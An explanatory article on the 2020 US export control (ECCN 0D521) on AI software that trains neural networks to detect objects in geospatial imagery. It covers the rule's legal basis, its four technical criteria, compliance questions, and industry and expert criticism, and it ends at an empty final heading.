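# The 2020 US export control on AI software for analysing geospatial imagery (ECCN 0D521)

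## What was the 2020 rule, and why was it issued?

On 6 January 2020 the United States began to require a licence to export artificial intelligence software for training neural networks to find objects, such as vehicles or houses, in geospatial imagery. Neural networks are machine-learning models that learn patterns from examples. Geospatial imagery means, loosely, pictures of known places on the Earth, such as satellite photographs. The requirement applied to every destination except Canada. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and administers US controls on dual-use exports, imposed it through *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020). Dual-use items have both civilian and military uses. This software, for example, can be used to find houses for a mapping company or vehicles for an army.

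The rule took effect on the day BIS published it, and BIS invited comments until 6 March 2020, so companies had to comply with the rule while they commented on it. The rule defined the software by four technical criteria. BIS initially imposed the control for one year and later extended it twice.

### How the United States controls dual-use exports

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of dual-use and less sensitive military items. Weapons proper fall under a separate State Department regime and are listed on the US Munitions List. The EAR's list is the Commerce Control List. Each entry describes an item, usually by its technical features, and has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). An exporter finds the entry that fits the product, then checks whether the reasons for control given there mean that exporting it to the destination country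 requires a licence.

Much of what American companies sell is on neither list. An item that is subject to the EAR but not on the Commerce Control List is classed as "EAR99", and it usually needs no licence unless it is going to an embargoed country or is intended for a restricted user or use. The imagery software was EAR99 until 6 January.

Many entries on the US list match lists that governments have negotiated together. The main forum for dual-use goods and conventional arms is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on what to control and then write the entries into their own national rules. The 2020 rule was unilateral, meaning that the United States imposed it alone, although BIS has long held that multilateral controls are preferable when practical. Unilateral controls are easier to get around because a buyer whom the United States refuses can look for the same thing elsewhere.

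### The 2018 Act and the fear of sweeping controls

The statute behind the EAR lapsed in August 2001, and presidents kept the regulations in force under emergency powers until Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in August 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* notes that the Act has no expiry date. *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), by the law firm Akin Gump, says that the Act codified long-standing BIS policies, and highlights one new requirement, that BIS lead a process to find and control "emerging" and "foundational" technologies.

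That demand is in Section 1758, now part of the U.S. Code. It directs the President to run a continuing process, across several departments, to identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security and that certain existing controls do not cover. Officials must consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether a control would slow its spread. The process must include public notice and comment. Commerce must then control whatever technologies are identified, at a minimum by requiring a licence for exports to countries under a US embargo, and the State Department must propose the same control to the relevant multilateral body. If that body has not adopted the control after three years, the responsible agency may decide whether national security justifies keeping it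 as a US-only measure.

Congress did not list the technologies. BIS began in November 2018 by asking the public how to identify them, in a notice titled *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*. The notice listed 14 "representative" categories, including biotechnology, quantum computing, robotics, hypersonics and brain-computer interfaces. BIS divided another category, artificial intelligence and machine learning, into eleven kinds. These included computer vision, with object recognition as an example. They also included speech recognition, machine translation and scheduling, which were already ordinary commercial software.

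BIS asked which specific technologies within these categories it should control, rather than proposing to control whole categories. It also said it did not seek to control fundamental research, which the EAR exempt. The notice still alarmed many readers, and BIS received more than 200 comments. Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020) described nearly three years of speculation about sweeping unilateral controls aimed at China. The firm's lawyers thought the notice had fed this speculation, "fairly or not", because BIS named very broad fields without describing any threat that existing controls failed to address.

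BIS then added few controls for more than a year. ArentFox Schiff's *US Issues First Unilateral Export Control on Artificial Intelligence Software* cites only five technologies, which BIS had added in May 2019 under Wassenaar agreements drafted before the Act. When BIS controlled a piece of AI software, it used a mechanism six years older than the Act.

### The 0Y521 series

BIS created the 0Y521 series in April 2012, in *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2012). A new product that no list describes is EAR99 by default and can go almost anywhere. A multilateral control on it may take years to negotiate, and the series lets BIS control it in the meantime. The series was empty at first; BIS wrote that it was "inserting an empty box to be filled" later. Arent Fox wrote in the headline of *BIS Publishes Final Regulation Creating 0Y521 ECCNs for Emerging Technologies* that the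 series made it easier for BIS to "Control First, Ponder Later".

According to Akin Gump, the government usually learns of an item when a company asks for a formal ruling on how the rules classify its product. Officials may find that no entry fits and that the product seems too sensitive to leave uncontrolled. Commerce can then place it in the series, but only if the Departments of Defense and State agree. The three departments must find that the item provides "at least a significant military or intelligence advantage to the United States" or that foreign policy reasons justify control.

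In 2012 one commenter complained that the word "advantage" was too subjective. BIS agreed that it needs some interpretation but said it wanted "a fairly high threshold". The foreign policy ground has no comparable threshold, and BIS declined a request to delete it. In January 2020 BIS cited both grounds, joined by "or", and did not say which applied to the imagery software. It also wrote that such items "may provide" a significant advantage, which is a little weaker than the regulation's wording.

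Once the departments agree, BIS publishes a final rule without first proposing it, and the licence requirement begins. BIS explained in 2012 that advance notice would probably harm national security, presumably because exporters could ship the item before the control arrived. Its technical advisory committees, through which industry advises the agency, see the drafts. Companies cannot use the ordinary appeals process against a listing, because BIS considers it a judgement about advantage or foreign policy rather than a technical classification. They can still send comments or ask BIS to amend the rule. BIS formally invited comments on the imagery software rule, though it did not have to.

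The listing lasts one year. During that year the government is supposed to decide how to classify the item permanently and, if it wants multilateral control, submit a proposal to the relevant body. BIS may extend the listing for a second and a third year only if the government has submitted such a proposal. In its 2011 draft, BIS treated three years as the limit, which some commenters found too long. The final version, however, allows the Under Secretary for Industry and Security to extend a listing past three years after finding that national security or foreign policy calls for it. This provision is still in *Regional stability* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

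The listing expires and the item becomes EAR99 again unless BIS extends the listing or moves the item to another entry. Automatic expiry is unusual for an entry on the Commerce Control List, and it was part of BIS's answer to those who feared that temporary controls would linger. In the 2020 rule, BIS set the expiry date at 6 January 2021 and announced a plan to bring the software before the Wassenaar Arrangement.

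The code itself is less cryptic than it looks. Akin Gump's lawyers explained that the "0" stands for the list's miscellaneous category and the "5" marks a US-only control. The "21" echoes Category XXI of the Munitions List, where the State Department has a similar power over miscellaneous military articles. The "Y" is a placeholder for a letter that gives the type of item:

| Code | Type of item |
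|---|---|
| 0A521 | Commodities |
| 0B521 | Test and production equipment |
| 0C521 | Materials |
| 0D521 | Software |
| 0E521 | Technology, such as technical know-how |

0D521 is the code for any software in the temporary, US-only series, not only for programs that analyse imagery. The Bureau of Industry and Security had already used it for biosensor software. In 2020 the Bureau listed the imagery software as "No. 1" under the code, which had no other entries in force at the time.

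### Why BIS acted

BIS gave little public explanation for the rule. It wrote that the government believed immediate control to be in the national security interests of the United States, but it did not publish the specific threat that prompted the rule or name any country, company or incident. Akin Gump noticed this gap on the day of publication. Officials reviewing licence applications ask whether an export could add to a country's military capabilities in a way that would destabilise a region's military balance, but this standard applies to everything in the 0Y521 series, so it is only a general hint of why BIS issued this rule.

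One guess is that a particular product started the process, though BIS has not confirmed this. It would fit Akin Gump's account of how items usually reach the series and would help explain why BIS described the software in such detail.

### What kind of control was it?

Lawyers immediately disagreed about whether the rule was the long-awaited first result of Section 1758. White & Case's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues First "Emerging Technology" Control* presented it as such, following from the Act and the 2018 notice. ArentFox Schiff also called the software BIS's first "emerging technology", though it acknowledged the five multilateral controls of the previous May in a footnote. Akin Gump said that BIS was still studying AI under Section 1758 and that this rule was only a 0Y521 control.

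Akin Gump's lawyers were puzzled that BIS had chosen the older route, since both routes cover new technologies. They said they did not know the reason but suspected it was speed. On their reading, Section 1758 requires BIS to publish a proposed rule and wait for comments, whereas a 0Y521 control can take effect at once. Their suspicion is unconfirmed but reasonable, and the documents give it some support. In November 2018 BIS had said that it expected the new process to lead to proposed rules, whereas the 2020 control took effect on publication. The U.S. Code does allow interim controls under Section 1758, such as telling an individual company that it needs a licence, but those controls apply to technology already identified through a process that includes notice and comment.

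The text of the 2020 rule supports Akin Gump's view. BIS cited the 2018 Act as its general authority but mentioned neither Section 1758 nor emerging technologies. However, when BIS extended the control for the second time, in *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), it called the software an "emerging technology" and described its actions since 2020 as "consistent with Section 1758".

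Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "emerging technology". BIS was using the phrase for 0Y521 items in 2012, six years before Congress gave it a statutory role, and the imagery software clearly qualifies in that looser sense. The wording "consistent with" does not establish that the software also went through the identification process that Section 1758 prescribes. The best reading is that BIS imposed a 0Y521 control and later described it as serving the purposes of the 2018 Act. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, does not seem to have thought that the rule fulfilled the mandate. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place* summarises a later report in which the commission criticised Commerce for not yet implementing the mandate.

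The "emerging" label may have affected investors. White & Case warned that technologies controlled as "emerging" under the Act count as "critical technologies", which gives the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States wider power to review foreign stakes in the companies that make them. ArentFox Schiff gave the same warning but based it on the software's place on the Commerce Control List, so the consequence may not have depended on the label. Akin Gump thought the choice of route would matter little to the content of any permanent control, since both routes lead to a multilateral proposal.

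### Was it the first export control on AI?

The US control list already covered one kind of AI software in 1997, so Akin Gump's description of the 2020 entry as "the first dual-use export control explicitly for a kind of AI software" is too strong as worded. The 1997 list, published by the Bureau of Export Administration (1997), as BIS was then known, had an entry for certain "expert systems", programs that reason from stored rules and facts. For national security reasons, it controlled those whose rules could depend on time and which had built-in means of handling the timing of rules and facts. A neighbouring entry covered "neural computers", which were hardware. Both entries remained in a later edition of the list's computer chapter, *Category 4*.

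BIS listed expert systems as one of eleven kinds of AI in its 2018 notice, even if nobody else had them in mind when they spoke of AI in 2020. ArentFox Schiff claimed only that the 2020 rule was the first *unilateral* control on AI software. The old entries are consistent with that claim, since they were imposed on national security grounds, where the United States usually follows multilateral lists. The evidence best supports a still narrower claim, that 0D521 No. 1 appears to have been the first US dual-use control written specifically for software that trains deep neural networks.

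## Which software did the rule cover, and what did exporters have to do?

The entry for 0D521 No. 1 covers geospatial imagery software "specially designed" to train a deep convolutional neural network that will automate the analysis of geospatial imagery and point clouds. The program must also have all four of the features that the Bureau of Industry and Security listed:

1. a graphical interface in which the user identifies objects, such as vehicles or houses, and so extracts positive and negative samples of an object of interest from the imagery and point clouds;
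2. normalisation of the scale, colour and rotation of the positive samples, which reduces pixel variation;
3. training of a deep convolutional neural network to detect the object from the positive and negative samples;
4. identification of objects in geospatial imagery with the trained network, by matching the rotational pattern of the positive samples with that of the objects.

A convolutional neural network slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across an image. At each position it multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values underneath and adds the results. The total is high where the image resembles the pattern in the filter. Filters in the first layers detect simple patterns like edges, and later layers combine those results into larger shapes, such as a wing. A "deep" network has many layers. Training means running the network on labelled examples and adjusting the filters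 until its answers are mostly right.

A point cloud is a set of measured positions in space, often made with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. In its technical note, BIS treats "point cloud" and "digital surface model" as the same thing, although surveyors normally use "digital surface model" for a map of heights made from such points.

### How the program makes a detector

Suppose an American company sells a desktop program that trains a neural network to find aircraft in satellite images. An analyst opens pictures of airfields and draws boxes around 40 aircraft, which become the positive samples. The analyst also marks things the network could mistake for aircraft, such as fuel trucks and cross-shaped buildings, as negative samples so that the network learns to reject them.

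Some of the 40 aircraft fill more pixels because the satellite's camera was sharper, some are hazy, and they point in every direction. These differences have nothing to do with what an aircraft is, so the program resizes the samples to a common scale, evens out their colours and turns them until every nose points up. Rotation is a bigger problem in pictures taken from above than in street photographs, where cars nearly always have their wheels at the bottom.

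Many developers handle rotation by data augmentation instead, keeping the original samples and adding rotated copies. With a version at every ten degrees, 40 samples would become 1,440, and the network would learn to recognise an aircraft at any angle. Augmentation adds variation to the training images, whereas normalisation removes it. BIS specified software that "reduces pixel variation", so a program that only augments its samples seems to fall outside the entry, even if it finds aircraft just as well.

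Matching the "rotational pattern" is the most obscure of the four features. It may be the counterpart of normalisation. A network trained only on aircraft pointing to the top of the picture could miss one pointing sideways in a new picture, so the program has to align them. For example, it could rotate each part of the new picture through a series of angles and look for a match at each. BIS did not say whether it meant this.

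### Changing one feature at a time

Akin Gump noted that BIS gave no guidance on the rule's terms, so the answers below are unofficial readings of the text. They follow the view of another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, that software lacking any one of the four features is probably outside the entry. Each row changes one thing about the aircraft program.

| Change | Still covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
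| No graphical interface: the user types commands and supplies coordinates | Probably not | The interface is a required feature |
| A network with no convolutional layers | Probably not | The text names only deep convolutional networks |
| A finished aircraft detector, sold without the training tool | Probably not | The detector trains nothing, and the buyer cannot pick samples |
| Rotated copies instead of normalised samples | Probably not | The copies add variation |
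| Photographs only, no point clouds | Probably | The text has "and" between the two, but the rule's title mentions only imagery |
| Interface and training code sold as separate programs that work together | Probably | Together they have all four features |

If the rule covered a means of making detectors but not the finished detectors, the company could train an aircraft detector in the United States and sell it abroad without a 0D521 licence. The buyer could then find aircraft but could not train the software to find something else, such as missile launchers.

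Exporters could easily take a program outside the entry by removing its interface, but moving the interface into a second program might not work. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warned that separate pieces of software would probably be covered if they met all the criteria when combined. It applied the same reasoning to source code stored in separate pieces.

Taken literally, the "and" in "geospatial imagery and point clouds" could exclude programs that read only photographs, and with them much of the satellite software that BIS presumably had in mind. Akin Gump's lawyers wrote "or" in their summary of the entry, so they do not seem to have taken the "and" literally.

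### What "specially designed" adds

"Specially designed" is a defined term in the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) describe the definition as "catch and release", meaning that one paragraph covers items broadly and another excludes some of them.

When an entry describes software by its function, the FAQs point to a test of whether development gave the software properties "peculiarly responsible" for that function. The Bureau of Industry and Security illustrates the test with a garage door opener, which sends a coded signal that could in principle set off explosives. Its short range and simple encoding do not make it specially designed for detonation. By the same reasoning, a general machine-learning library is not specially designed to analyse satellite images just because someone could use it for that.

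The definition also has a broader provision that covers software and components. To balance it, BIS releases from the definition any software that matches the function and performance of software already used in an uncontrolled product in production. Some of the other releases apply only if the company has documents from the time of development, such as concept designs, marketing plans or contracts.

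Cooley's *Commerce Zooms in on AI Software for Geospatial Imagery Analysis* (2020) warned that the term "specially designed" can sometimes capture software merely capable of use with deep convolutional networks. The warning is fair, but the term's breadth probably made little difference here, because the rule covered only programs with all four features.

### Doubts about the wording

The EAR do not define "geospatial". Akin Gump noted that the word could mean only images and lidar data from satellites and surveillance aircraft, or any data tied to a place, which could include lidar from cars, footage from rooftop security cameras and a panoramic phone video with embedded GPS data. The firm also asked whether matching "rotational patterns" just means comparing views of an object from different angles. If so, it suggested, commenters might tell BIS whether most image-recognition software does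 the same.

SPIE, the optics and photonics society, raised similar doubts in a comment to BIS. SPIE's *Export Control on Artificial Intelligence Software May Have Unintended Consequences* lists four undefined terms: "geospatial imagery", "deep convolutional neural network", "rotational normalization" and "rotational pattern". SPIE thought BIS probably meant only aerial imagery, but feared that later officials could read the words differently. ArentFox Schiff expected engineers to ask how many layers make a network "deep".

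SPIE's concern about rotation applied to networks with built-in ways of handling it, such as RotEqNet and Harmonic Networks. RotEqNet applies each filter at several angles, so nobody has to rotate the samples beforehand. On a plain reading this is not normalisation of the positive samples, but it could easily count as matching a rotational pattern, so SPIE had good reason to ask for definitions.

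Some lawyers warned makers of self-driving cars about the rule. Braverman and Wong (2020) added "Including Some Used for Autonomous Vehicles" to the headline of *U.S. Adopts Strict Controls for Export of Certain Geo-Spatial Imagery Software Technology*. The title of another law firm's alert, Procopio's *U.S. Commerce Department Bans Export of Certain Self-Driving Vehicle Software* (2020), overstated the rule, since BIS had imposed a licence requirement, not a ban. Both alerts mention car navigation as a use of geospatial technology in general, but neither explains how self-driving software would meet the four criteria. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020) called the entry "highly circumscribed" and pointed instead to companies that analyse satellite or other aerial imagery.

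Hogan Lovells' reading is more convincing for the software inside a car than for the tools engineers use to train its detector. The car's software contains a finished detector and gives the driver no way to pick samples. When training detectors, however, engineers often redraw lidar data from the road as a view from above, in which other vehicles point in every direction. A training program that normalised those rotations might have all four features, if "geospatial" includes data gathered on roads. A self-driving company therefore had some reason to check its internal tools, especially if it shared them with engineers abroad.

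### Licences and updates

The licence requirement applied even to exports to close allies. It also applied to sending a covered program from one foreign country to another or transferring it within a foreign country. Foreign software could also fall under the rule if it contained enough of the American program. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the regulations generally apply when controlled American software makes up more than 25 per cent of the foreign product's value, or more than 10 per cent for the most heavily restricted destinations.

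Companies had to determine whether the rule covered their software, though they could ask BIS for a formal classification. ArentFox Schiff advised them to try classifying it themselves first and to document their reasons, because BIS could take a long time to answer while it sorted through comments on the rule. SPIE expected the rule's vague wording to lead to a very large number of requests.

BIS told licence applicants to include detailed descriptions and technical specifications. Officials then decided case by case, under a standard that White & Case reported as concerning a region's military balance. Akin Gump expected officials to consider the software's sensitivity, its intended use and the buyer. Wilson Sonsini warned that a licence could take three months or more. The firm put the maximum administrative fine at about $305,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever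 was greater, and noted that BIS could impose it even on a company that did not know it was breaking the rules.

The EAR contain many "license exceptions", which let exporters ship a controlled item without applying for a license. For this software, BIS allowed only the part of one exception, GOV, that covers exports made by or consigned to a department or agency of the US government. Other parts of GOV cover cooperating governments and NATO agencies, and Wilson Sonsini included these in its description of the exception, but BIS did not make them available for this software.

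The lack of other exceptions created a problem for existing customers. Exporting a copy before 6 January broke no rule, ArentFox Schiff explained, but a customer who later sent that copy to another country could commit a violation. The American seller would probably need a licence to send any update, even a bug fix, because the exception that often covers software updates did not apply.

### Foreign employees

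The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* counts the release of source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export, called a "deemed export". Source code is the version of a program that people write and read. The definition expressly excludes object code, the version that a computer runs. A foreign employee in California could therefore use the finished aircraft program without a licence but would need one to read its source code.

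For this purpose, a foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a member of a few protected groups, such as certain asylees. The rule therefore affected engineers on work visas such as the H-1B, but not Canadians. Akin Gump noted that a company would need a licence to show the code even to a foreign employee who had written it. Procopio advised companies to keep foreign nationals in their US offices out of "activities involving" the software. This went further than the rule required, because merely running the program was not a deemed export.

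### Foreign investors

The imagery software counted as a "critical technology", so some foreign investors in the companies that made it had to notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. This requirement could apply to a minority stake that gave the investor no control.

In January 2020, whether a filing was mandatory depended on both the technology's classification and whether the company used it in certain industries, which ArentFox Schiff's *CFIUS 2.0* explains were defined by standard industry codes. From 15 October 2020, the requirement depended instead on whether the company would need US authorisation to export its technology to the investor, or to certain foreign owners behind the investor, according to Baker McKenzie's *CFIUS Final Rule Aligning Critical Technologies Filing Requirement with US Export Controls* (2020). Because 0D521 software needed a licence for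 every country but Canada, the new test could apply to investors from almost anywhere, subject to the Committee's exemptions.

### What the rule left out

BIS controlled the software but not the related "technology", which in the EAR means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. This includes blueprints, manuals and spoken advice. An engineer needed a licence to show a foreign colleague the source code, but this rule did not require one to explain how the program worked. Braverman and Wong cautioned that other entries on the control list might still apply to geospatial products outside 0D521.

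The rule also did not cover services or hardware. Akin Gump noted that it did not apply to products that use or benefit from the software. Berkeley Lab's *Issuance of Export Control Regulations*, a notice to staff at the government-funded research laboratory, repeated the point and asked them to report any software that matched the description. A company that kept the aircraft program in the United States and sold foreign customers only the results, such as counts of aircraft at an airfield, would apparently have been selling a service and so needed no 0D521 licence.

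Published software is not subject to the EAR, except for certain encryption software and files for making firearms, and neither exception affects imagery software. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* counts software as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for example on a public website. The exemption for fundamental research could also apply, although ArentFox Schiff warned that the definition of such research is complicated.

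An open-source program with all four features would therefore have needed no licence. The Linux Foundation's *Understanding Open Source Technology & US Export Controls* (2020) reached the same conclusion about the 2020 rule. The foundation, which supports many open-source projects, added that the criteria sounded more like a commercial product than an open-source project, partly because training would require a set of positive and negative samples. This second argument is weaker, because the user picks the samples in the interface and the entry does not require the seller to supply any.

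The exemption covers published code but not everything built from it. A company that adapted an open-source tool, added an interface and kept its own version private would have to check that version against the entry like any other product. Even so, Robert Cheetham, the founder of the mapping-software company Azavea, told CIO Dive that the amount of work done in the open in the field narrowed what the rule could cover. A company could apparently have avoided the licence requirement by posting its code for anyone to download.

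## Should AI export controls be narrow or broad, and how was this rule received?

A government can try to keep AI software from foreign armies in several ways. It can put a broad category, such as computer vision, on its export control list and require a licence for every program in it. It can list one narrowly defined product, as BIS did in January 2020. It can also leave the software off the list and require a licence only for particular uses or buyers.

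A broad listing would cover both a program for training aircraft detectors and a phone app that recognises garden plants, whereas a narrow listing could exclude the app. Under a control based on uses and users, a company could sell the training program to a Danish mapping firm without a licence but would need one to sell it to a blacklisted military institute.

### Arguments before the rule

More than 85 per cent of the responses to BIS's 2018 notice on emerging technologies concerned AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Trade Controls* (Viski, Jones and colleagues, 2020), a study by the Strategic Trade Research Institute and the University of Maryland. Many of those responses suggested that AI controls would be very hard to write.

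Matheny (2019), director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, told BIS that software was a poor target for export controls because people can easily copy or steal it and lawyers cannot define it crisply. Matheny expected a vague control on "AI" to make conscientious researchers share less than the law allowed, while brazen ones used the ambiguity to avoid complying. Matheny accepted narrow controls in rare cases, mainly for products that authoritarian states could misuse, such as AI tools designed for police or national intelligence work. Software for finding vehicles in satellite images might fit that exception, although Matheny was thinking more of censorship and mass surveillance.

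The Internet Association, a trade group for internet companies, took a similar position in *Internet Sector Calls For "A Measured And Deliberate Approach"*. It supported protecting national security but thought that broad or unclear rules would hurt small companies most, because they have the fewest resources to work out what the rules mean.

The broad approach had some support in Congress, where Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in 2019 to make it harder to export major emerging technologies to China. Leung, Fischer and Dafoe (2019) argued against this kind of policy in *Export Controls in the Age of AI*. In their view, export controls work best when the countries imposing them dominate the market, so that a refused buyer has no other supplier, and they work better on large physical objects that leave through a few ports. AI software fits both conditions poorly, since the United States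 has a clear monopoly over few of its components and a program can be sent abroad over any internet connection.

Leung and colleagues also argued that past controls had hurt American companies. A 1999 law put communications satellites on the Munitions List, and they thought this contributed to a fall in the American share of the satellite components market from 90 per cent in 1995 to 56 per cent in 1999. Most of those four years came before the law, which weakens the evidence. Their encryption example is better. Controls in the 1990s did not stop encryption products from spreading, and they cost American companies hundreds of millions of dollars in sales.

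### Relief that the rule was narrow

James Lewis, a technology expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said in Reuters' *U.S. Government Limits Exports of Artificial Intelligence Software* (2020) that officials wanted the 2020 rule to stop American companies from "helping the Chinese make better AI products that can help their military". He expected companies to welcome the rule because they had feared a crackdown on most AI hardware and software.

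BIS never named China as the reason, so this is an outside expert's reading, but such software has clear military value. Defense One's *US Government To Restrict Sale of AI for Satellite Image Analysis* reports that the American military had far more satellite and video footage than its analysts could look through. The Pentagon had set up Project Maven to have AI pick out the parts worth a person's time. Other armies presumably have the same problem. A graphical interface would let an intelligence analyst who cannot code build a detector for a new type of vehicle, which may be why BIS made the interface one of its four criteria.

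Lawyers at two firms thought the rule might be a sign that later controls would be narrow. Flicker, Dayanim and Hutchison (2020) of Paul Hastings wrote in *New Export Regulations on AI Software Could Signal Narrow Approach* that it could foreshadow "a more targeted and restrained approach" to emerging technologies. They emphasised the phrase "specially designed", which they read as excluding software that could analyse satellite images but was not developed to do so. Ropes & Gray suggested that fears of sweeping controls may have been "unfounded", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Recently Released Export Control Signals BIS Intent to Narrowly Control Emerging Tech* (2020).

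The rule was a narrow emergency control on one product, which makes it poor evidence of how BIS would use a much wider mandate. Flicker and colleagues themselves pointed out that BIS had used an emergency procedure that predates the 2018 Act. Lawyers also disagreed about how narrow the rule was. Cooley read "specially designed" as a broad term, and Akin Gump warned that the entry "could be quite broad" depending on how officials defined its criteria.

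### Complaints from industry

By March 2020 the Internet Association was objecting to the narrow rule too. It told BIS that the rule covered imagery unrelated to national security, as well as widely available machine learning. It said that without major changes the rule would help foreign developers overtake American ones.

Other companies focused on the wording. Viski and colleagues quote a comment in which Uber asked BIS to define its terms accurately so that the rule would not accidentally cover other software. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, wanted BIS to tie the controlled imagery to uses needed for conventional weapons or weapons of mass destruction. That would have made the rule's purpose clearer, but it might also have left little for it to control, since a program for finding vehicles works the same way whether the vehicles are tanks or delivery vans.

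In Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce's Export Control on AI Software Causing Confusion, Industry Says* (2020), Sanjay Kumar, the head of the World Geospatial Industry Council, said that for companies that now had to supply software without AI, "it's like supplying a human body without blood". This was an exaggeration, because BIS required a licence for one type of training software and did not make anyone remove AI from a product. Kumar was more persuasive when he said that the council's members were in a "gray area", unsure whether the rule applied to them.

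Barbara Ryan, an adviser to the same council, thought the rule so specific that it must have had a particular target, and asked, "What's behind this? Who do they want to target?" She wondered why BIS had not isolated that company or country instead. Her view is compatible with the complaint that the rule was vague, because BIS wrote a long list of conditions without defining the words in them. A control on one buyer would have spared everyone else, but it would also have been easier to evade, for example by buying through a company in another country.

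Several people objected that BIS had not asked for comments before the rule took effect. An unnamed trade expert in the car industry said BIS officials readily admit that they are not technologists and rely on industry to tell them what a draft rule would cover.

An earlier software control suggests that they had a point. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control "intrusion software", which is used for hacking. Viski and colleagues recount that when the United States tried to adopt the control, companies objected so strongly that the government withdrew it and negotiated a narrower version, with many more exemptions, in 2017. BIS had its reasons for acting without notice in 2020, but companies had to comply with wording they had not been able to comment on beforehand. In April 2020 some industry representatives said they had heard nothing from BIS since commenting.

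### Aitel's technical objections

Dave Aitel, founder of the security company Immunity, made the most detailed technical criticism in *We Need a Drastic Rethink on Export Controls for AI*. Aitel first objected that the rule contained no numbers. In Aitel's view, a good control leaves no room for interpretation, so a chip exporter knows that a 15-nanometre chip is allowed and a 7-nanometre chip is not.

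The arguments over what "deep" and "rotational pattern" meant support Aitel here, but it is hard to think of a numerical threshold that would have helped. A developer could easily stay under a limit on the number of layers in a network, and a network with fewer layers might find tanks just as well. A limit on accuracy would be difficult to apply because a program's measured accuracy depends on the test images as much as on the program. BIS later used numerical thresholds to control AI chips and model weights, where it could count computing operations.

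Aitel also argued that three of the four criteria describe ordinary machine-learning work: building an interface, normalising the data and training a network on positive and negative samples. Aitel considered only the remaining criterion, the matching of rotational patterns, to be special.

The rule covered only programs that met all four criteria, so even Aitel's reading leaves most machine learning uncontrolled, which weakens his objection. The technique in the second criterion is also less common than he suggests, since many developers add rotated copies of images instead of normalising them.

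The objection does show how much the rule's scope depended on the fourth criterion. If officials took "matching the rotational pattern" to mean recognising an object from any angle, the criterion would exclude very little, and the rule would cover much more of the software that people use to train detectors on satellite images, though still not machine learning in general.

Aitel's best point was that the same code could work on medical images or 3D games without falling under the rule. Cells on a microscope slide have no natural top or bottom, so a program for training tumour detectors might normalise rotation just as an imagery program does. Its maker could export it without a 0D521 licence because it was not specially designed for geospatial imagery. A foreign buyer could then try it on satellite pictures, probably after adapting it to handle map coordinates and very large files. Requiring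 software to meet all four criteria does not solve this problem, because each extra criterion exempts some harmless software but also gives a determined buyer another way to find an uncontrolled substitute.

Aitel described the rule as part of a drift towards "end-use" controls, and Viski and colleagues also discussed it under that heading. In the usual legal sense it was a list-based control, because the need for a licence depended on the program's design and features, whatever the buyer planned to do with it. The entry required a licence for covered software even if the buyer was a foreign forestry agency that wanted to count trees, but it did not require one for the tumour program even if the buyer was an army.

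### Could buyers get the software elsewhere?

If a refused customer can buy an equally good program from another country, the control only deprives the American seller of a sale. Ken Montgomery of the Computing Technology Industry Association told Export Compliance Daily that companies, universities and governments around the world could build such software. SPIE cited evidence that countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement might already have gone beyond what the rule described. China is not a member, so even if the Arrangement had adopted the American proposal, it would not have bound Chinese developers.

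Montgomery's and SPIE's claims are about capability and progress, so they do not settle whether a buyer in 2020 could have bought a replacement for the American product. A complete, reliable program that an analyst can use on the first day may be much harder to find than the techniques inside it. Akin Gump had advised companies to tell BIS whether foreign software existed and whether it was comparable in quality.

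Aitel pointed to a number of public projects that already implemented the controlled technology or came close. Published software needed no licence, so a foreign army could use any of these that were good enough. This is stronger evidence against the rule than the general claims about foreign ability. It also casts doubt on the military or intelligence advantage that BIS gave as one possible ground for the control, since such an advantage is hard to see if comparable software was free to download.

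### General-purpose tools and specific products

In February 2020 CSET published a more detailed proposal, *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn, 2020), which separated general-purpose AI software from software for a specific application. Flynn compared general-purpose libraries to a machinist's shop in which developers make specialised tools. American companies give these libraries away because outside programmers then improve them for free and new employees already know how to use them. Controlling them would therefore conflict with the companies' wish to spread their code, and Flynn thought it would damage American research without stopping anyone.

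Flynn was much more favourable to controls on application-specific software. This software is expensive to make and companies earn money by selling it, so they already have a reason to prevent copying. Such controls might even please AI researchers who dislike helping repressive governments. However, Flynn thought existing rules already covered this software, or could with modest extensions aimed at particular uses and users.

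The main text of the brief does not discuss the imagery rule, and the software does not fit neatly into any one of Flynn's categories. It was built for one field and looked like a commercial product, which makes it a suitable target for export controls. But it was also a development tool, because customers could use it to make detectors for aircraft, houses or anything else visible from above. The finished detectors are closer to Flynn's idea of a narrow tool, and the rule probably did not cover them.

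Flynn's claim about existing coverage does not quite fit this case either. The imagery software was EAR99 until 6 January, so BIS had found at least one gap. Flynn's reasoning suggests filling it with a control on military users, which would not have restricted sales to mapping companies in allied countries.

Flynn's brief presented controls on the machines that make AI chips as the most promising option. This equipment cannot be downloaded, as software can, and firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands sold about 94 per cent of it by Flynn's figures. A single firm made the photolithography machines Flynn used as an example, producing a few dozen a year at $116 million each. Flynn opposed broad controls on the chips themselves unless controls on the equipment came first, arguing that buyers who were refused chips would make their own. When the United States stopped Intel from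 supplying processors for a Chinese supercomputer, China used domestically designed ones, and the supercomputer became the fastest in the world.

### Controlling uses and users

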